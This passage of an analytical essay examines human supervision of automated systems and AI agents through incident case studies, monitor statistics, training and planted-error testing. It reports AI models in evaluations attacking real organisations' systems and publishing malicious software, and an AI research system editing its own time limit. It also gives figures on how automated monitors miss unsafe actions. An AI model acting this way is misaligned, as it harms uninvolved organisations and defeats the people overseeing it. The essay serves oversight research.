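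Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews to support their claim that long use of agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. If so, experience could make supervisors worse, contrary to Anthropic's interpretation. The interviews can't show whether this happens, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once and did not measure their skills. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the laboratory fieldwork and Mitchell's paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

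### What a log and an observer can each establish

If the supervisor approves the restart of the sixth server, the log records the command, the time and the approval. The entry is the same whether the supervisor had never heard of the demonstration, had forgotten it or had just learned that the client had cancelled it. Usage records can show how often people approve, reject and interrupt, and how those habits vary across a very large number of sessions. They can seldom show whether a decision was suitable, unless the harm or a complaint appears in the same session.

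An observer in the office might hear the sales colleague mention the booking, and could ask the supervisor about it after the restart. This kind of fieldwork can establish what someone knew and why it did or didn't affect the decision, but not how common such cases are. The fly case proves that a correct answer can conceal an unacceptable method, but doesn't show how often this happens.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed supervision more directly, by having 19 people think aloud while supervising a coding agent on a task of their own for up to about 40 minutes. Sessions of that length can capture people's reasons, but not the habits that Anthropic's users developed over hundreds of sessions. Researchers could combine the two approaches by picking real permission prompts at random and asking users, a few minutes after they answered, what the command would do and whether they knew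 anything relevant that the agent did not. Each answer would be linked to a logged decision, so the researchers could count how often users had such knowledge and how often it changed the outcome.

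## Accidents and incidents in which supervision was tested

After a serious accident, investigators can often compare a machine's logs with video, documents and interviews about what its supervisors knew. Usage records rarely allow this comparison. The five cases here range from 1983, when an officer correctly distrusted a false alarm, to 2026, when the supervisors themselves were mistaken about what was going on.

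### Two alarms, twenty years apart

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he had no power to launch anything himself. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

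Petrov explained his reasons years later to David Hoffman of The Washington Post, in *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (1999), and to Pavel Aksenov of the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world* (2013). He had learned to expect a massive first strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer.

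A calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose an officer at first thinks a real attack and a malfunction equally likely. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show that few, the probability of a real attack falls from 50 to about 4 per cent. Petrov, however, told the BBC that he had put the odds at about even.

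Petrov had good reason to doubt the warning, but no proof that it was false. An engineer could have written his general knowledge into the software, for example as a rule to discount warnings of small attacks, but that rule would also have screened out a real small attack.

The US Army's Patriot crews had much less information to act on during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist.

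The UK Ministry of Defence investigated the first case in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

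The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Petrov's report was easier to correct, since ground radar would have picked up any real missiles some minutes later.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack, when there would be no time to question each track. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board pointed out that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error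 with a one-in-a-million chance per observation was likely to occur.

Someone in the coalition knew where the Tornado was, but that knowledge did not reach the Patriot crew. Hayek thought people on the spot need such outside information. Adding a person to the decision did little good when that person saw the mistaken symbol the computer displayed and had learned to believe it.

### A supervisor who was not watching

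On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat and could take control at any moment by braking or steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from sensor data and cabin video. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

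| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
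| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber's operators knew that people cross roads in such places. Their training included dummies that stepped into the road, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The supervisor therefore had important knowledge that was missing from the software. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

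The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show throughout this trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. People in the out-of-the-loop experiments described earlier were slow to take over from a failed system, but this operator had hardly any time to take over. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

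Uber had also removed or weakened many of the safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

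About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The company had cameras in the cabins but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the ten months or so to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

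Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. An alert at that point would probably have come too late, since she looked up only a fraction of a second later and still could not prevent the crash.

The supervisor had an advantage here only because the software lacked knowledge that engineers could have given it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

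### A driverless car and a distant supervisor

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her too. According to Cruise, the car registered the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman.

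Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Seeing a person fall in front of the car and then feeling a bump would have been reason enough to stop and look.

Cruise had a remote assistance team, but Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening. They may have had very little time, since a car at walking pace covers 20 feet in about five seconds. Even someone with a clear view and a stop button would have had to recognise within that time that the woman was under the car.

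People also failed to pass on information after the car had stopped. Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators and city officials on 3 October. In those briefings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, assuming that officials would watch the video and ask questions. In three of the meetings, however, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

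California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which later suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise had this crucial information when the regulators supervising it did not.

### When the supervisors had the wrong picture

A series of security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026 is strong evidence against the view, suggested by Petrov's decision and the Tempe crash, that people have the knowledge machines lack and need only attention, time and authority to use it.

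Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a live connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew about it. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents, in seven runs, in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems.

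In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model wrote early in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated.

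In its longer September assessment, Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised that it was acting on a real system. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the original had received, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias against treating evidence as real, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original had to raise the question unprompted.

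Clearer signs that the internet was real also did little to change the model's actions. When Anthropic added them and reran the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. It gave up its original plan every time only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22 per cent of reruns.

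Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic reran this session too, with different information added:

| Information added | Reruns in which the model accessed or attacked the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
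| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A clear statement about permission made a large difference, while more facts about the company made almost none. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their scope experiments. The supervisors could have supplied such a statement, since Anthropic had never meant to permit an attack on a real company. But their instructions did not say which systems were part of the exercise, because the supervisors thought the models could not reach any others.

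The supervisors knew what they would permit but lacked the models' evidence that the systems were real. Someone with both would have stopped the attacks. The supervisors had wrongly told the models that the tests had no internet connection, and two of the models interpreted most of what they found to fit that claim. Anyone watching live who also believed it might have made the same mistake.

Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on the records. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. But that classifier would have blocked only 7 per cent of an unreleased research model's actions, compared with 66 per cent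 of Mythos 5's, possibly because the research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, but had no real-time monitoring that would have revealed the problem. It found the first three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. That search missed an incident from January, which was discovered in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed the intrusions either.

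The January incident poses the biggest problem for oversight that relies on agents to ask for help. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the task. The command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. A working command to end the task might have prevented this. When Anthropic gave the research model explicit permission to abandon an impossible task, it stopped every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

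None of this justifies leaving such decisions to the agent, since the models misread evidence they already had. Like the warehouse robot in Tong's example, they could have reported something that people could not see. But the robot's sensors had correctly identified the damaged bracket, whereas these models mostly explained the danger away.

### What case reports cannot show

Supervision succeeded in some of these incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026 in which a human reviewer refused a harmful contribution from an AI agent that the institute was testing. But we can't infer how often supervision works from such successes and failures, because people investigate and publish only a small and unusual selection of events.

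Suppose supervisors in one industry stop 90 of every 100 dangerous decisions, and supervisors in another stop only 10. If one in ten of the missed decisions causes an accident that someone investigates, the first industry produces one report and the second produces nine. Every report describes a supervisor who failed, although supervisors in the first industry do their job well. A reader who doesn't know how many dangerous decisions there were can't tell from the reports which industry has better supervision.

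Failures that cause no harm also go unreported. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was in the way, and without the later crash there would probably be no public record of it. Routine successes, such as an officer dismissing a false alarm in ten seconds, leave even less evidence.

Hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Petrov's doubts look wise because we know the alarm was false, but if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would look like a disastrous failure to follow procedure. The Patriot crew's decision is also easier to criticise once we know that the symbol on the screen was a Tornado. A fairer test is to give other people only the information available at the time and ask what they would do. Anthropic's experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5 comes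 close to this, though the direct question revealed what to look for.

Early explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, and was encouraged that its research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. When it reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten further actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

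The account of an incident also depends on who investigates and what they can find out. Petrov's case rests largely on his own memories, which he gave to journalists many years later. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Without those data and the cabin video, the official account might have been different. People may also have reason to shape their accounts when a report could determine who gets the blame.

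Quinn Emanuel acknowledges in its Cruise report that it did not interview the regulators, could not determine conclusively which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, and did not assess the safety of the cars. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Anthropic also investigated its own models, though it has signed an agreement with the evaluation group METR for an independent investigation.

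Case reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and of how it happened. To learn how common it is, researchers need records selected without regard to the outcome. Uber's cabin recordings were such records, and a random sample could have shown, months before anyone died, how often operators looked away from the road.

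## How to design the supervisor's task and training

Random sampling is good for measuring how often supervision fails, but it finds individual mistakes slowly. Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them unsuitable, and that its automated monitor misses 17 per cent of unsuitable actions and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of suitable ones, the rates Anthropic first published for auto mode. The monitor flags about 57 actions a day, about 17 of them unsuitable, and misses about 3 unsuitable ones.

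| What people check | Time per day | What a perfect reviewer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, for 20 seconds each | about 56 hours | all 20 unsuitable actions |
| The 57 flagged actions, for four minutes each | under 4 hours | about 17 a day |
| 200 random unflagged actions, for 20 seconds each | just over 1 hour | one on about one day in 15 |

Real reviewers would do worse, especially if they checked every action, because only one in 500 is unsuitable and people tend to overlook rare targets. If they caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would find about 3 of the 20 unsuitable actions in 56 hours of work. About three in ten flagged actions are unsuitable, so a reviewer has good reason to look hard at each one.

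To find the three remaining misses, people should check actions where they have information the monitor lacks. This can work better than checking a random sample. Suppose 200 of the unflagged actions affect machines that several teams share. The monitor can identify the shared machines but has no data on when anyone needs them, so two of the three daily misses are among these 200. Checking them takes an hour, the same as checking the random sample, and could find two unsuitable actions a day.

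The random sample is still worth an hour, because the 17 per cent miss rate may be far too low. On requests that left their scope open, auto mode missed 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it checked. At that rate, 14 unsuitable actions would get through each day. Over 60 working days, a sample of 200 a day would contain about 17 of them, compared with 4 at the lower rate, so the company would learn which rate was closer to its own.

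### Deciding things before the agent starts

Passi and Singh call what people do before an agent begins "steering", and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as a lock on the sixth server or limits on which folders the agent can open, how much computing time it can use and which actions it can take without approval. Guidance means revising the plan, breaking a big job into smaller ones or explaining the task, for example by telling the agent about the client demonstration.

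Stating the scope of a request has better experimental support than most measures here, although researchers wrote the statements used in the tests. Users often reject plans, which suggests that they have preferences they could state at this stage.

A limit controls an agent only if the agent cannot change it; otherwise, it is just a stated preference. Passi and Singh describe a failure of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

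Once work is under way, approval matters most for steps that nobody can undo. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewing related actions together, after the agent has completed a logical unit of work. But the supervisor has to review restarts beforehand, because afterwards the client's data is gone. A supervisor who sees nine server names on one list may be more likely to stop at the sixth than one who answers nine identical prompts. However, a list is easy to skim, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposal.

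### What the supervisor sees and how much

Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They recommend showing a few cues that suit the task instead of a complete log. For a restart, these might be the machine's owner, its next booking and whether its memory holds unsaved data. These facts should come from the calendar and the machine, because the agent's own account can create false confidence, as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study seemed to do.

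A display can also be too helpful. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. If a screen presents everything so well that its users don't have to think, they may learn little about the process and struggle when the screen fails.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors record their own view of some decisions before seeing the agent's recommendation. This might help prevent the error radiologists made of counting the same evidence twice, because it would separate what the person knew from what the software added. It also takes time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so it probably suits only a few serious decisions a day.

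Answering the agent's questions takes the same attention as reviewing flags and the random sample. If a supervisor can concentrate for six hours a day, the flags take almost four and the random sample just over one. The remaining hour allows about 30 questions at two minutes each, so an agent should look up what it can and ask only about the rest. If the company doubles the number of agents without adding staff, the flags alone take seven and a half hours. Supervisors would then have to spend less time on each flag, whatever the written procedure requires.

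Research on airport security gives some idea of how to limit a supervisor's workload. European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether screeners perform worse in longer sessions. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners worked through an hour of images. Those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes detected threats no better than those who worked straight through, but they reported less distress.

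Buser then followed screeners at an airport for four months, with sessions of up to an hour. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they handled many images per minute. They could stop early if they felt tired, so the result may make long sessions look better than they are. Still, reviewing flagged actions is more like this work than like watching a dial, because each item needs a decision. Limiting the pace of review may therefore matter more than limiting the length of a session.

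### Which facts to give the monitor

When a supervisor stops a restart because of a booking, the reason is worth recording. From a note such as "reserved, see sales calendar", engineers can learn which input the monitor lacks, which they could not learn from "rejected" alone. False alarms can be just as informative. If 10 of the 40 each day concern test machines that the monitor mistakes for live ones, labelling those machines would save 40 minutes of review a day.

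Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then redesign the system or the task. They distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. The same person may do both, but someone who spends the whole day clearing flags will have no time for systemic oversight.

Giving the monitor every available fact leaves people with less to contribute, which may be a disadvantage. This issue arose in the child-protection trial in Colorado, where a narrow risk score left the new allegation for the social workers to consider. Whether a company should withhold a fact from the monitor depends on how complete its records are and how people respond.

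Suppose the unsuitable restarts all involve bookings, and supervisors catch 60 per cent of them without a monitor that reads the calendar. The company then connects the monitor to a calendar that contains 90 per cent of the bookings, so the monitor catches 90 per cent of the unsuitable restarts. Supervisors stop thinking about bookings and catch only 10 per cent of the remaining restarts. The monitor and supervisors together still catch 91 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), far more than before.

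If the calendar contains only half of the bookings, the same change gives 55 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), slightly worse than leaving the job to people. Telling supervisors which bookings never reach the calendar would be better than withholding it. If they went on catching 60 per cent of those bookings, the total would rise to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that it is usually best to share the data and tell people exactly what is missing from it.

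### Training for what the monitor misses

Training should put practice in the underlying work ahead of practice with agents, because skill in the work helped people find silent coding faults, while experience with agents did not. General warnings about AI are a weak substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Attempts to improve diagnosis by training people out of their biases have also had inconsistent results, which is a reason for caution about another proposal from Mitchell and colleagues, to teach supervisors to notice when their attention is fading.

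Knowing a particular system's blind spots seems more useful, and may be part of why the Colorado social workers used their score well. A supervisor could learn which inputs the monitor receives, study its recent misses and practise on pairs of cases that differ only in a fact the monitor doesn't receive. Feedback should help too, as it seemed to in the coding experiment. The evidence for this kind of training comes from these related results, not from a trial with supervisors of agents.

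### Planted errors

Airports test screeners during normal work with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. According to Buser, they do this to about 1 to 4 per cent of images. The system records whether each screener notices the planted item. Screeners also see threats more often, which should raise detection.

Screeners can detect more threats without getting better at telling threats from harmless items. In Buser's laboratory study, screeners detected more threats when half of the images contained one than when one in eight did, but they also raised more false alarms because they had become more willing to call something a threat. Planted errors could similarly make people who supervise agents more willing to flag a problem, which is helpful if a miss does far more damage than an unnecessary stop.

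The random sample of unflagged actions is a good place for planted errors, since it would otherwise contain almost nothing to find. At the airports' rates, a daily sample of 200 would include 2 to 8 planted errors. Buser found that a screener's score becomes reasonably reliable after about 100 planted items, a number one supervisor would reach in 13 to 50 working days. Even then, a measured catch rate of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so a manager who judged supervisors on a single week's results would mostly be measuring luck.

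The planted errors also have to be ones the automated monitor would miss. An obviously destructive command tests whether the supervisor is paying attention, but the monitor would catch it anyway. A better test is a proposed restart that conflicts with a booking the supervisor has heard about, shown on a screen where approving it has no real effect. Buser cites a study in which about a third of the projected threats looked unrealistic, so screeners could learn to spot the fakes. Real errors that were missed in the past would make more convincing tests.

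Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Airports largely avoid this problem when they test screeners with planted threats, because a knife in a bag is not a scanner error. Planting mistakes in an agent's work, however, makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Telling the supervisor immediately after each test that the mistake was planted should reduce the damage to trust and give useful feedback.

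Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a supervisor misses planted errors, this should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which a company could later use to rate its staff, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. A supervisor who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the review window open for longer.

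### Practising the takeover

A supervisor who notices a mistake when an agent is halfway through a database migration still has to decide what to do about it. In the plants Bainbridge studied, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge.

How much a person can do depends on how fast the system fails. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would automate it. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the system if no reliable automatic response exists and the damage would be unacceptable.

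For cases in between, operators can learn a few responses thoroughly enough to give themselves time to think. A drill for the migration might run the agent on a copy of the database and stop it at an unannounced point. The supervisor would then have to work out which records had moved, and either finish the migration or reverse it. Timing the drill would also show whether the company's emergency plan is realistic.

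No simulator can cover faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well as fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation. She based her case for practice on reasoning and earlier research on plant operators, not on a trial of takeover drills.

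### The irony of automation

These drills are necessary partly because automation removes ordinary practice. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks. The person must then monitor a system that was installed because it does the job better, and take over when it fails. As the system becomes more advanced, the person's contribution may become more crucial, but they have fewer chances to prepare for it.

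Her example was the control of an industrial process. An experienced operator can change its output smoothly with a few well-timed actions. An operator whose skill has faded may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, which makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or the operator's own mistake. People take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

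Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skill. Agents may create a similar gap between today's experienced programmers and people who learn to program by approving an agent's code. Reassuring results from a study of experienced programmers might therefore not apply to these newcomers.

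To remedy this, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, proposes something similar for office work and compares it with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. The article offers no new evidence that the practice works.

### Measured skill loss in endoscopy

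The best-known measurement of skill loss after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study's design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

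The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI software, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Romańczyk was surprised and suspected overreliance on the AI, according to Fortune (2025).

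The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. For example, women made up 62 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could have missed others. Zhou also notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and had too few cases to analyse each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

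*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the AI, while they used it and after its removal. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

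| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds fell by 31 per cent. The Norwegian data therefore make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

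The comparison is rough because the doctors in Norway judged polyp size by eye, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas and cancers. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. They had gained well over a year's experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Growing experience could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but the doctors might have improved more without the AI.

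Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two main results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI. A change of habit would explain this better than lost knowledge, since doctors with 28 years of practice are unlikely to forget it in three months. In another study, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was marking growths.

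If habit is the problem, alternating between assisted and unassisted work may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this rotation, but the Polish doctors were already alternating, and their unassisted work still got worse. This doesn't prove that rotation fails, because no group used AI all the time for comparison. But it suggests that performance should be measured on periodic manual days, since practice alone may not protect the skill.

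### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight needs critical judgement, knowledge of the work and a current understanding of what the agent is doing. They argue that long use of AI weakens all three, so the people who supervise most become the least able to do it.

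Autonomous agents add a second danger, which Bainbridge did not have to consider. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models. A tired supervisor approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If the company counts those approvals as successes, training can favour agents whose output discourages close reading, which makes the next supervisor's job harder. This is a reason to give the system the facts behind a supervisor's decisions, and to check approvals against independent evidence before using them.

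The argument is plausible, but much of its support comes from outside the supervision of agents, including self-reports and a small study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy studies are closer to agent supervision, although those doctors still guided the camera themselves. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice than they did and might lose more skill, but these studies can't establish that. No one has demonstrated the training loop in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

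One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn the harder task.

If watching long streams of harmless actions wears people out, a more practical reply is to automate most of the review. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that an automatic alarm had to monitor for rare faults because people could not sustain the monitoring themselves. Anthropic's classifier supports this approach, since it caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. So does a trial Sánchez describes, in which physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76 per cent with help from GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

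The reply is convincing when all the evidence is provided, as it was in those tests, but it does not help when evidence is missing, such as a booking that nobody entered in the calendar. Automation also leaves people with fewer and stranger cases, which worsens Bainbridge's problem of practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. In the example of 10,000 actions, checking only the flags instead of everything saves about 52 hours a day. An hour of manual practice for each of five supervisors would use less than a tenth of that.

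Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Software can help detect this, for instance by sending the monitor known bad commands every morning. If the monitor normally flags about 57 actions a day and one day flags 30, the drop is unlikely to be chance. But if a team starts using its idle servers for client demonstrations, the monitor can still pass its tests and flag the usual number of actions while missing a new kind of mistake. A supervisor who talks to the sales team may be the first person able to notice.

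## What authority a supervisor needs

A supervisor who notices a mistake can prevent it only if they can act in time. Suppose a supervisor is aware of 80 per cent of the bookings that restarts would disrupt, but can stop only 10 per cent of restarts in time because each stop needs a manager's approval. If the two are independent, the supervisor prevents 8 per cent of the harmful restarts. Training that made the supervisor aware of every affected booking would raise this only to 10 per cent. Authority to stop restarts without approval might let the supervisor act in time on 90 per cent of them, which would raise it to 72 per cent with no extra knowledge.

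### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They consider each condition necessary and the four together sufficient. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. In the server example, the supervisor must be able to hold the sixth restart before it begins. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A cancel button is a pseudo-option if the agent checks for cancellations only after finishing its queue. A button that halts all nine restarts is a real option, though an unattractive one if the other eight are urgent.

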